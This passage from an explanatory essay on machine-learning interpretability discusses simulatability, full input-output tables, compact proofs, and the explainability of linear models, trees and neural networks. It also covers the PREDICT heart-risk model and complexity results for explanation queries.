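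But several orders of magnitude is a wide range. At the same speed, a one-minute limit allows 12 multiplications and a one-day limit allows 17,280. Most of the linear models people might argue about fall between those numbers. Lipton's reply is enough to rule out large neural networks, but it doesn't help much in deciding between a regression with 20 features and one with 200.

Any exact limit also faces the old philosophical puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap if someone removes its grains one at a time. A linear model with one coefficient is small enough to hold in mind, and adding a single coefficient never seems to make a model too large to hold in mind. If it never does, then a model with a million coefficients is also small enough, which is absurd.

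Research on working memory offers one way to defend a sharp limit on a model's size. Cowan's evidence includes tasks in which people become markedly slower or less accurate once they have to hold more than about four items. If people had to keep a model entirely in their heads, and each coefficient took up one chunk, a fifth coefficient could make the model too big to hold in mind. But Cowan says psychologists still disagree about whether working memory has a fixed number of slots or is a limited resource that people can spread thinly over many items. If it is a resource, there may be no sharp limit even for models held entirely in the head. People who read a model on paper are in a different situation anyway, because they don't have to remember every coefficient.

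Treating simulatability as a matter of degree is more promising. Suppose, for illustration, that a person working through a model by hand makes a mistake in 1% of the steps. The chance of finishing n steps without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ, which is 78% for 25 steps, 37% for 100, and under 1% for 500. Each added coefficient lowers that chance slightly, though no single one makes the model impossible to simulate. The mistake in the puzzle is to ignore these small reductions.

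On this view, a cut-off is a convention, like a speed limit. Suppose nurses have a 99% chance of getting each step of a score right, independently of the other steps. A hospital that wants them to add up the score correctly at least 90% of the time could then allow up to ten steps, because 0.99¹⁰ is just over 90% and 0.99¹¹ is just under. The limit of ten would depend on the 90% target, which the hospital would have to justify by how much harm a wrong score does.

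## The view that listing every input and output is enough

Input-output enumeration means listing every possible input of a model together with its output. On this view, people understand a model if they can write out that table and inspect it. It doesn't matter how the model computes the outputs or whether anyone can hold it in mind. The three-condition loan rule easily meets this standard, even when a neural network implements it, because its table has eight rows.

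### The case for the full table

A full table is exact as long as the model always gives the same output for the same input, whereas an approximation such as LIME's can be wrong about the model.

A full table also lets an auditor find any unusual behavior, however rare. Suppose a developer has secretly made the 25-condition loan model approve one combination of answers that it should reject. An auditor who tries a million random combinations has only about a 3% chance of finding it, but one who compares the full table with the written rule row by row is certain to.

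People can check other properties in the same way. A regulator might want to know that meeting an extra condition never turns a loan approval into a refusal. A computer can check this by comparing each row with the rows that differ from it in only one condition. That takes 12 comparisons for three conditions and 419,430,400 for 25, which a computer can still do quickly.

The trouble is that each extra yes/no input doubles the number of rows.

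| Yes/no inputs | Rows | Reading time at one row per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 388 days |
| 784 (a 28 by 28 black-and-white image) | about 10²³⁶ | about 10²¹⁸ times the age of the universe |

A computer can handle the third table but not the fourth. It also couldn't handle a table of every input and output for a language model. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens.

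### What a complete table leaves out

Even a table of manageable size may not explain much. Gambhir and colleagues argue that a look-up table allows only point-wise explanations, meaning that it can explain an output only as the value stored for that input. Their objection that a look-up table can't predict unseen cases applies to a table of past data, but not to one that covers every possible input.

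The first objection is a little too harsh, because the table does show what would have changed a decision. A rejected applicant who meets 12 conditions can look at the 13 rows that add one more condition and see that all of them end in approval. But the table doesn't state the pattern across all the rows, so someone still has to find it.

### How a language model recalls athletes' sports

Sometimes there may be no pattern to find. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried to work out how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They studied Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model they found that could do this well for many athletes.

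The Google DeepMind team started from a large list of athletes in Wikidata and kept 1,500 who played baseball, basketball or American football and for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. The team acknowledges that this may have let in some lucky guesses. Each prompt began with an example about golf to avoid favoring any of the three answers.

The researchers then removed or simplified parts of the model to see which ones mattered. The first two layers combine the pieces of the athlete's name. The next five, the lookup layers, turn the name into an internal representation that contains the sport, and a later part of the model reads the sport from it. When the team replaced that later part with a simple linear classifier, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The team also gave the model just the name and disabled the connections between words after the first two layers.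 The classifier could still read the correct sport for 85% of athletes immediately after the lookup layers, and for up to 94% from later layers.

That narrowed the lookup to five layers with about 50,000 neurons, but the team could not explain how those neurons perform it. One hypothesis was that the earlier layers scramble each name into a unique code, which the later layers look up. However, the sport became steadily easier to read across the layers that were supposed to do the scrambling. Each time the team ruled out a hypothesis, many similar ones remained. The team also trained small networks to memorize random labels for pairs of whole numbers, and these networks were no easier to understand.

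The lookup is easy to understand by the enumeration test, because its table has 1,500 rows and a person could read it in 25 minutes. Anyone who thinks the researchers were still missing something must expect an interpretation to provide more than a table.

### Why the table may be the only interpretation left

Google DeepMind argues that there may be nothing to find beyond the list of inputs and outputs. The team defines a pure memorization task as one where past examples help with new ones only by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's team.

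The argument relies on a distinction between microfeatures and macrofeatures. A microfeature, such as being Michael Jordan, applies to one example or a few closely related ones, while a macrofeature, such as having the first name George, applies to many. If a macrofeature helped to predict the answer, the model could use it to generalize, and the task would not be pure memorization. So whatever the network computes on the way to its answer must be either an irrelevant macrofeature or a mixture of microfeatures.

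A neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, for example, computes

3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …,

with one term for each athlete. This is itself a look-up table, and the network's output is a sum of such tables. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the algorithms that networks learn, usually look for simple steps with meaningful intermediate results. Pure memorization has no meaningful intermediate results, so the team concludes that the only interpretation of this kind is the full list of inputs and outputs.

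The athletes don't fit the definition perfectly, because the last piece of a name gives some clue to the sport and the model may also pick up on the name's cultural origin. The team calls such tasks "memorisation with rules of thumb" and compares them to forming English plurals, where adding an "s" usually works but people have to memorize exceptions such as "children". Researchers can hope to find the rule of thumb inside a network, but not a reason for each exception.

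The argument also doesn't show that a memorizing network has to be disorganized. A network could use one neuron per athlete. It would still be a look-up table, but an engineer who wanted to correct one athlete's sport would know which neuron to change. The definition of the task rules out a general rule, but it doesn't rule out a tidy layout, which the team looked for in Pythia and did not find. The team also suggests asking why a model gives an answer instead of how, for instance by tracing the answer to particular training examples.

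### Tables with and without a short description

The difference between a rule and pure memorization is measurable. At one bit per row, 1 for approve and 0 for reject, the 25-condition table takes up 4,194,304 bytes. The sentence "approve anyone who meets at least 13 of the 25 conditions" takes up fewer than 60 bytes.

Now suppose the bank fills in the table by tossing a coin for each row. There are 2³³'⁵⁵⁴'⁴³² possible tables, and each needs its own description. Fewer than 2ⁿ descriptions are shorter than n bits, so fewer than one table in a trillion trillion has a description more than ten bytes shorter than the table itself. A random function of 25 inputs therefore almost always needs about 4 MiB, whether the bank describes it with sentences, trees or neural networks, as long as the bank fixes the method of description in advance.

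Gambhir and colleagues compare interpretability to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. By that measure, listing a coin-toss table is about the best anyone can do. But a short program doesn't guarantee understanding. A few lines of code for a pseudo-random number generator could fill all 33,554,432 rows with what look like coin tosses, and knowing the code would hardly help a person predict a row. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program for a table, so failing to find a pattern doesn't prove that there isn't one.

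### Which inputs belong in the table

Whether a model passes the enumeration test depends on which inputs people decide to count. The Google DeepMind team points out that any neural network has a look-up table once someone restricts it to a finite set of inputs. For a model that reads handwritten digits, that set could be the 70,000 images in the standard MNIST collection, or 280,000 if it includes four slightly different crops of each image.

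A table of 70,000 rows is easy to store and check, but it doesn't cover the next digit somebody writes. A table of all 10²³⁶ black-and-white images would cover it, but nobody could produce that table, and nearly all its rows would be meaningless patterns of dots. The loan model doesn't have this problem, because the 25 yes/no boxes on the application form determine which inputs are possible. Enumeration works best for models like this, with a short, fixed list of inputs.

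### Proofs that are shorter than the table

People who know how a model works may be able to prove something about every row without checking each one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. This task has 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to check them all.

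The networks give each number a weight, known as attention, and mostly copy the number with the largest weight. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight.

The researchers used this knowledge to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. One of their proofs checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. To cover 50, 12, 7, 30, for example, it checks simpler inputs that keep the largest number and the last one, such as 50, 12, 12, 30 and 50, 7, 7, 30. Because attention averages over the numbers, a network that is right on all the simpler inputs must also be right on the original input. Shorter proofs use more of the mechanism and replace parts of the network with approximations, assuming the worst-case error.

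| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

Checking every input gives the best guarantee and requires no understanding of the network. It is the right method for anyone who only wants to know how often a model is wrong, if they have enough compute. The shorter proofs matter because checking every input is rarely feasible, and because they test whether an explanation is right. A proof that relies on a badly wrong explanation gives only a weak guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

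The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. When the researchers approximated several parts of a network at once, they had to assume the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

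### Later work on compact proofs

The method has since helped to test competing explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Earlier researchers had disagreed about how such networks work. A proof based on one of their explanations guaranteed an accuracy of 0% for every network. A proof based on Wu and colleagues' own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, and many of these did not work as the explanation described. Wu and colleagues don't treat a failed proof as strong evidence against an explanation, since the network's actual accuracy may be higher than the proof guarantees.

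*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier researchers had established what one layer of such a network does by running it on all 3,481 inputs. Yip and colleagues call this a "null interpretation" because it gives no understanding of how the layer works. They found that the layer's neurons approximate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, which let them prove upper limits on the approximation's error without running every input. In their main network, these limits were 48% to 70%, depending on the part of the calculation, while the actual error was 3% to 5%, so the explanation seems to be right but incomplete.

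Both teams had to devise their proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the activity in many layers of a network into a shared set of features. The method gives meaningful limits for single layers, but the errors are still too large to guarantee anything about a whole language model, even one with only 33 million parameters. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) likewise notes that proof-based methods still work only on small models.

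Researchers can prove claims about larger models if the claims are weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes what an attention mechanism does on one input and proves that it does the same on all sufficiently similar inputs. The method works on pretrained transformers, but it covers only a small region of the input-output table around each input, and only the attention mechanisms, not the model's final output.

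## Describing the whole model, its parts, or one prediction

A proof about a network's attention mechanism, or about inputs close to one example, describes only a fraction of what the network does. People who accept the proof can still disagree about how much of a model a description must cover before the model counts as interpretable.

### Molnar's three levels

In *Methods Overview*, Molnar recommends asking whether an approach makes the entire model interpretable, parts of it, or only its predictions.

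| Level | Molnar's examples |
|---|---|
| Entire model | a small decision tree; a linear regression with few coefficients |
| Parts of the model | one coefficient in a regression with hundreds of features; one rule in a huge decision list |
| Single predictions | the path that led to a decision tree's output; the stored images that an image classifier matched to a new one |

The image classifier is a hypothetical version of k-nearest neighbors, and Molnar considers the k matching images a full explanation of a prediction. A skeptic could ask how the classifier measures similarity, which the images don't show.

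Molnar calls "entirely interpretable" a tough and fuzzy requirement, and would apply the term only to very sparse linear regressions, very short trees and the like, "if at all". He gives a reason for this doubt in *Scope of Interpretability*, in an earlier edition of his book. Nobody can picture the flat surface that represents a linear model with five features, so people who try to understand one look at its weights instead. Having to picture the whole model is a very demanding standard. As Räz points out, a reader can learn a whole linear function by testing it in one place, which doesn't require picturing it.

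The earlier edition also lists explanations for groups of predictions. A bank might want one that covers everyone over 60 whom it turned down.

### Meaningful parts and predictable training

Lipton calls interpretability at the level of parts "decomposability". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes an interpretation as a mapping from a model's parts to concepts that people understand. The mapping may omit some parts, and in a transformer it usually omits internal components such as attention heads, because nobody gave them a meaning in advance.

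A model can be decomposable without being simulatable. Suppose a hospital's risk score adds up points for 2,000 diagnoses and test results. A nurse can say what any item means and how many points it adds, but scoring one patient at five seconds per item would take almost three hours. Some simulatable models are also not decomposable. If a lender bought a model with five inputs labeled only F1 to F5, its staff could work out every score by hand without knowing what any of the inputs measured.

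Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns the training procedure. For linear models, training can be proven to reach a unique solution, even on unseen data, but no such proof exists for modern deep learning. A linear regression on 10,000 unnamed inputs can therefore be algorithmically transparent without being simulatable or decomposable. But the solution is unique only if no feature is an exact weighted sum of the others, as Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*. If a dataset records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, infinitely many pairs of weights fit it equally well.

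Algorithmic transparency is useful to a company that retrains a model every night without human supervision. It is little help to someone who wants to know how the finished model treats people, because a person can understand the training algorithm without seeing the model it produces.

### Why a coefficient depends on its neighbors

Anyone can state a coefficient, such as "each extra year in a job adds 2 points", without looking at the rest of the model. But as Molnar points out in *Scope of Interpretability*, the statement always assumes that the other features stay the same. For example, a model of house prices may give the number of rooms a negative weight, which looks like a mistake if the reader overlooks that the model also includes the size of the house. If two houses are the same size, the one with more rooms has smaller rooms, and buyers may pay less for those.

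Sometimes the other features can't stay the same. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, from the developers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, predicts hourly wages from a 1985 survey of 534 workers. The model's coefficients lower the predicted wage by about 7% for each extra year of age and raise it by about 8% for each extra year of experience. But experience in this dataset is almost exactly age minus years of education minus 6. Workers who don't go back to school therefore gain a year of experience with each year of age, so their predicted wage rises by about 1% a year, which neither coefficient shows on its own.

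The developers then refitted the model on different subsets of the data. The coefficients for experience and age always had opposite signs. When they left age out, the coefficient for experience became much steadier.

More data doesn't always solve this problem. Sharma and colleagues predicted the temperature below which materials become superconducting, using 81 features of their chemical composition. With samples of 16,200 materials, the model accounted for 73.5% of the variation in this temperature among materials outside the training data, almost the same as within it, and the weights were fairly stable. But the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass had weights of opposite sign, even though they carry similar information and correlate with the temperature in the same direction.

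A simple case shows how this can happen. If two features are almost identical, weights of 1 and 0 give nearly the same predictions as weights of 5 and −4, since either way the features contribute about one unit between them. Statisticians measure the problem with the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²),

where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features can predict. Values above 10 are a common warning sign. The weighted mean of atomic radius had a VIF of about 10,000, which means that the other features predict 99.99% of its variation, and it also had one of the largest weights in the model.

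Ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the weights, removed most of the sign changes. But Sharma and colleagues warn that changing the size of the penalty can drastically change the pattern of weights while hardly affecting the predictions. When several equally good models have different interpretations, Molnar calls this the Rashomon effect, after a film with four incompatible accounts of a murder.

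A coefficient still shows exactly how the output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. That is enough to check the model's arithmetic, but a physicist can't learn from it alone whether atomic mass matters.

### What an auditor needs and what an applicant needs

The main argument for requiring a global description is that an auditor has to approve a model before knowing who will apply. Local descriptions cover only the cases someone has looked at, and some don't hold even for very similar cases. Lipton notes that changing a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map.

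In the bank's tree for the 20-condition loan rule, an applicant who fails the first ten conditions gets an exact and complete explanation ten lines long. That explanation covers 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible applications. An auditor who reads the paths of 1,000 applicants has seen at most 1,000 of the tree's 352,716 leaves, or less than 0.3%. The tree meets the standard of explaining each decision, but not the standard that someone who reads it knows what it does in general.

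Methods called global don't necessarily solve the auditor's problem. Molnar says most of them describe a model's average behavior on a dataset. Suppose owning a car adds 5 points for half of a bank's applicants and subtracts 5 for the other half. The average effect is zero, and an auditor who sees only the average might conclude that the model ignores car ownership.

An applicant who was refused a loan usually just wants to know why, and perhaps what to change. A description of how the model treats all other possible applications would not help. A local description can also be simpler than any accurate global one. In Molnar's example, the price of an apartment may not rise in a straight line with its size, but for an apartment of 100 square meters, it may nearly do so between 90 and 110.

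Lipton thinks an explanation lets people contest a decision only if it gives clear reasons based on claims that can be proven false, and offers some way to change the decision if they are. A path through a decision tree meets the first condition. If the path includes a missed payment, for example, an applicant can show that the bank recorded it by mistake. Molnar thinks explanations that show how a different input would change the output are suitable for justifying decisions, because they report the model's actual predictions. He is more doubtful about using LIME and Shapley values in high-stakes cases, because they add their own estimates on top of the model.

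But an applicant who suspects discrimination may need more than a local description, because one path can't show how the model treats other people with similar records.

### A test that covers parts and combinations

In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) propose a test for whether a whole model is explainable. They define an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and purpose. A model is explainable if it has an accurate explanation that the audience can understand and that serves the purpose.

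The test treats a model as a graph in which nodes are inputs, calculations and outputs, and connections show where each number goes next. Someone who wants to explain the model divides the graph into pieces. For each piece, they must state what it does and give evidence of a kind that their audience accepts. Merry and colleagues compare this with medicine, where a patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing the heart, while a pharmacologist can check the trials behind the claim.

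Evidence can be mathematical or experimental. Suppose the claim is that one piece of a model produces a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50, and the piece computes

f(age) = b(age − 50)² + c, with b > 0.

The squared term is zero at 50 and positive at every other age, which proves the claim. When the formula is too complicated for such a proof, a researcher can remove the piece thought to produce the U-shape and see whether the shape disappears. This is weaker evidence, because the model might still behave differently on an unusual input. A saliency map or a list of important features may serve as evidence for an explanation, but it doesn't count as an explanation here because it contains no claim about what the model does.

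An explanation has full structural coverage if every node belongs to a piece with a valid claim, but it also needs to show how the pieces combine. Someone may know that one piece computes a risk from age and another a risk from blood pressure without knowing whether the model adds the two risks, multiplies them or does something more complicated. Each combination therefore needs its own claim and evidence, up to a final claim about the whole model. When every combination has both, the explanation has full compositional coverage.

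Merry and colleagues also distinguish an explainable model from an explained one. A model is explainable if a complete explanation exists, even if nobody has written it yet. Progress toward writing it depends on how much of the model has been covered so far. In a small graph with one input, two hidden nodes and one output, explaining the route through one hidden node covers two of the four nodes, that hidden node and the output. The input isn't covered, because it also feeds the unexplained hidden node.

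### Five coefficients, 10,000 coefficients, and trees

A linear regression with five features is easy to describe in terms of its parts and how they combine. Each feature can be described with a claim such as "this adds 2 points per unit", supported by its coefficient, and the model adds the five contributions together.

With 10,000 features, structural coverage is just as easy, if tedious, but explaining how the features combine is difficult. Merry and colleagues argue that most audiences learn only that the model is linear from the true statement "All 10,000 contributions add up." They suggest grouping the features, for instance into demographics, lab results and medications, and explaining each group before explaining how the groups combine. If the features fall into meaningful groups, the model may be explainable despite its size. If an automated process generated the features, there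 may be no such groups. Merry and colleagues conclude that a regression of this size is most likely not explainable in any useful sense, though they allow for exceptions.

They are more lenient with decision trees. They describe each path with a claim of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this", and the combination with the claim that exactly one path applies to any input. They consider that simple and comprehensible, and set no limit on the number of paths. By this reasoning, the bank's 352,716-leaf tree would count as comprehensible. But "exactly one of these 352,716 paths applies" is no more informative than "these 10,000 contributions add up", so an audience that rejects the statement about the regression should also reject the one about the tree.

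### A dense network with 336 connections

A dense network is one in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Merry and colleagues consider one with 4 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 neurons and 1 output. It has 37 nodes and

4 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 1 = 336

connections. To explain it, someone must find pieces that do something describable, and a piece could be any subset of the connections. There are 2³³⁶ subsets, or about 10¹⁰¹. In a sparse network, a neuron that feeds only 3 of the 16 neurons in the next layer gives a hint about where a piece begins and ends. A dense network gives no such hints, so Merry and colleagues conclude that the search is intractable.

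The lack of visible boundaries is a better argument that the network is hard to explain than the number of subsets. The number can't be the reason, because a linear regression with 336 features also has 336 connections, and therefore exactly as many subsets, yet anyone can see how to divide it up. But the lack of visible boundaries doesn't rule out every dense network. The bank's two-neuron loan network is dense and still passes the test. One neuron counts the conditions an applicant meets beyond the first, the other counts those beyond the second, and the eight-row table confirms that the difference gives the right decision.

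### The PREDICT heart-risk model

The most detailed case is PREDICT, which about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. It has 12 predictors and 3 interactions, with separate coefficients for women and men. The model adds up a patient's contributions to get a total η and converts it to a risk:

risk = 1 − S^exp(η).

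S is the chance that someone with a total of zero goes five years without a heart attack, stroke or similar event. For women it is 0.9832, so a woman with average age, blood pressure and cholesterol ratio, and no other contributions to her total, has a risk of about 1.7%. Smoking multiplies the rate of these events by 1.86, which raises her risk to 3.1%. If she also has diabetes, the rate rises by another factor of 1.72 and her risk is 5.3%.

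Merry and colleagues wrote one claim about each predictor. They sorted the predictors into four groups (demographics, clinical measurements, smoking and other illnesses, and medications), then wrote a claim about each group and one about the whole model. They included interactions in the claims about single predictors. For example, they claim that diabetes roughly doubles a woman's rate at age 40 but raises it by only about 43% at 70. They conclude that PREDICT is explainable and that they have explained it.

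The explanation contains at least two mistakes. First, it lists former smokers' risk as 15–25% higher than that of people who never smoked, but the increase is 8–9% in the evidence printed below. Second, the interaction between blood pressure and blood pressure medication appears in both the blood pressure formula and the medication formula, so anyone who adds up the groups as written counts it twice. For a woman on medication whose blood pressure is 20 points above average, this makes the rate about 8% too low.

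The two mistakes show that a model can be explainable even when a published explanation of it is partly wrong. Both are easy to correct, so they don't show that PREDICT is unexplainable. Merry and colleagues drafted their explanation with an AI tool, then checked it by hand, and they regard the paper's readers as further checkers. Each claim appears next to its evidence, which makes it easier for readers to check.

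### Who decides whether a combination is explained

Much of the test is objective, since people can check whether every node has a claim and whether a formula supports it. But it has no rule for deciding whether a statement about a combination explains anything. The audience decides that, and Merry and colleagues say the limit of what people can explain is an empirical matter. They wrote the PREDICT explanation for academics with experience of predictive models and did not test it on doctors or patients, so they haven't shown that PREDICT is explainable to either group.

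*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* partly addresses the problem of empty statements by requiring the description of each component to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what the component does. This rules out descriptions such as "a mathematical function", but not a list of 10,000 coefficients with the instruction to add up the contributions, because that reconstructs the model perfectly. The framework can penalize the list for its length, but it also includes a penalty for matching the components to human concepts, which varies from person to person. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), whether a model built from suitable parts counts as interpretable likewise depends on a reference user.

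Merry and colleagues present their test as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable in some other way. This conflicts with one of their formal definitions, which uses "if and only if". It also conflicts with their statement that dense networks are not inherently explainable, because a sufficient test can't show that a model is not explainable. Failing to find an explanation doesn't show that a model fails the test either, since a model passes as long as an explanation exists.

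They also suggest that regulators could approve only models that come with a complete explanation, and reject the rest or limit them to research. That may be a sensible way to put the burden of proof on developers, but a rejection would mean only that the developer had not explained the model to the regulator's satisfaction.

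## The view that interpretability is how cheaply questions can be answered

In Merry and colleagues' test, an audience decides whether an explanation explains anything. Barceló and colleagues proposed a way to compare classes of models without asking people. They chose a few precise questions about a model's decisions, called explainability queries, and worked out how much computation each one takes. They call one class of models more interpretable than another for a given query if the query is computationally easier to answer for that class.

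Their example is a journal that uses software to reject papers. The editor could tell an author that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough to get the paper accepted. Or the editor could say that the software rejects any paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, whatever else it contains. The editor could also say that the journal accepts only one in 20 papers that cite nothing it has published. These replies answer three queries: minimum change required, minimum sufficient reason and counting completions.

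### Three questions about an orchid

*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) uses a decision tree that separates Cattleya orchids from other orchids by four yes/no features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth (spreading sideways by new shoots). A points score can express the same function. It gives 3 points for sympodial growth, 2 for fragrance and 1 for each of the other two features, and a total of 5 or more means Cattleya.

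Suppose an orchid has all four features and scores 7. The minimum change required is the smallest number of features that must change to alter the output. Without sympodial growth the orchid scores 4, so one change is enough.

A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. Sympodial growth and fragrance give 5 points on their own, and no single feature does, so the minimum sufficient reason has two items. The tree's path for this orchid tests all four features. A path through a tree always fixes the output, but it can include many unnecessary tests.

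Counting completions means fixing some features and counting the ways of filling in the rest that give a positive output. If a botanist knows only that the flowers are fragrant, there are eight ways to fill in the other three features. The plant is a Cattleya in four of them, the ones with sympodial growth.

### Easy and hard problems

All three queries are trivial with four features, so the comparison is about how the work grows as models get larger. A problem is in P (polynomial time) if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of "easy".

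NP contains the yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is slow. An example is whether some of the numbers on a list add up to exactly 1,000. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no known algorithm solves them all in polynomial time. coNP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a "no" answer when given a counterexample. #P ("sharp P") contains the problems of counting solutions instead of finding one. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems thought to be hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly. The results below assume that these classes differ in difficulty, including that P is not equal to NP.

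Barceló and colleagues compared free binary decision diagrams, linear classifiers, and neural networks with ReLU neurons, all with yes/no inputs. Free binary decision diagrams are flowcharts whose branches can rejoin and which never test a feature twice on one path, and they include all decision trees.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
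| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The table partly supports the folk ranking. Every query is easier to answer for decision diagrams than for neural networks, and every query except counting is easier for linear classifiers than for neural networks.

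### Why trees and linear models cannot be ranked

Linear classifiers win on minimum sufficient reasons, while trees win on counting. The reason lies in how a computer can use each form.

In a linear classifier, each feature of the orchid is worth a known number of points. To find the smallest sufficient reason, a computer sorts the features by value and takes them in order, most valuable first, until the ones it has taken guarantee the result on their own. The same sorted list gives the minimum change. But counting completions requires counting the combinations of weights that reach a threshold, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each added feature.

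A tree makes counting simple because every input ends at exactly one leaf. A computer works out how many inputs reach each positive leaf and adds up the totals. To find the minimum change, it checks each leaf with the opposite output, counts the tests on the path to that leaf that come out differently for the orchid, and takes the smallest count.

The smallest sufficient reason is harder to find, since it has to rule out every leaf with the opposite output. One feature may rule out many of these leaves and another only a few, and the best combination need not include the feature that rules out the most. Barceló and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees. It is easy to find an irreducible sufficient reason, from which nothing more can be removed, by starting with all the features and dropping each one in turn if the rest still fix the output. The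 result may not be the smallest sufficient reason.

Counting for linear classifiers also becomes easy if the weights are small whole numbers. The orchid score has only eight possible totals, from 0 to 7, so a computer can keep a tally of how many combinations produce each one. With long decimal weights, every combination may have a different total. This gives some support to Rudin and colleagues' preference for small whole-number weights. Even with long decimal weights, a computer can quickly approximate the count closely. Neither method works for neural networks in general.

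### Networks with 6 layers and 36 layers

The results for neural networks already hold for networks with a few layers, so these classes of problem can't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore turned to parameterized complexity, which divides hard problems more finely by treating one quantity as small, in this case the number of changes allowed.

They proved that, for the minimum change query, networks with 3t + 3 layers are more interpretable than networks with 9t + 27 layers, for every positive whole number t. When t = 1, this compares 6 layers with 36. The proof limits the precision of the weights and assumes that a certain hierarchy of complexity classes doesn't collapse. It doesn't establish that 6-layer networks are more interpretable than 12-layer ones.

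For other queries, width may matter more than depth. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied networks whose weights and neuron outputs are all +1 or −1. Computing exact Shapley values for these networks stays hard when the depth is fixed, but takes polynomial time when the width is fixed. This counts against a general rule that shallow networks are more interpretable, though it doesn't contradict the earlier result, which concerns a different query and different networks.

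### Questions about one decision and about all of them

The queries so far are local. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) compared them with global versions in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. A set of features is a global sufficient reason if any two inputs that agree on those features get the same output.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum sufficient reason | local harder | global harder | local harder |
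| Check a sufficient reason | same | global harder | same |
| Is a feature redundant? | local harder | same | local harder |
| Is a feature necessary? | same | same | global harder |
| Counting completions | same | same | same |

A question about all inputs can be easier to answer than a question about one input. A single decision can have an enormous number of irreducible sufficient reasons, but a model has only one irreducible global sufficient reason. It consists of every feature that ever affects the output, so a computer can check the features one by one instead of searching for the best combination. For a tree, it can do this by comparing leaves in pairs.

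This check is hard for a linear classifier. Suppose four features have weights of 6, 10, 14 and 1. If the threshold is 21, the last feature matters only when the others add up to 20, as 6 and 14 do. If the threshold is 23, the others would have to add up to 22, which they never do, so the last feature is redundant despite its nonzero weight. The other three features have only eight combinations to check, but 50 would have more than a quadrillion.

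The global sufficient reason query is coNP-complete for both linear classifiers and neural networks, so it doesn't support the common view that linear models are more interpretable.

Trees aren't necessarily easy to understand as a whole. For the bank's 352,716-leaf tree, the global sufficient reason is "all 20 conditions". That is quick to compute and useful to an auditor checking whether the model uses a forbidden feature, but it doesn't show how the conditions combine.

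### Ensembles and additive models

Bassan and colleagues asked whether an ensemble is hard to interpret because of the number of models in it, their size or their type. They studied the three original queries, the query for checking a sufficient reason, and Shapley values.

Sufficient reasons and minimum changes are easy to find for a single linear model, but intractable for even two combined. Suppose one model outputs yes if a weighted total is at least 1,000, and the other outputs yes if the same total is at most 1,000. Both output yes only if the total is exactly 1,000, so finding such an input means solving the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to an exact total.

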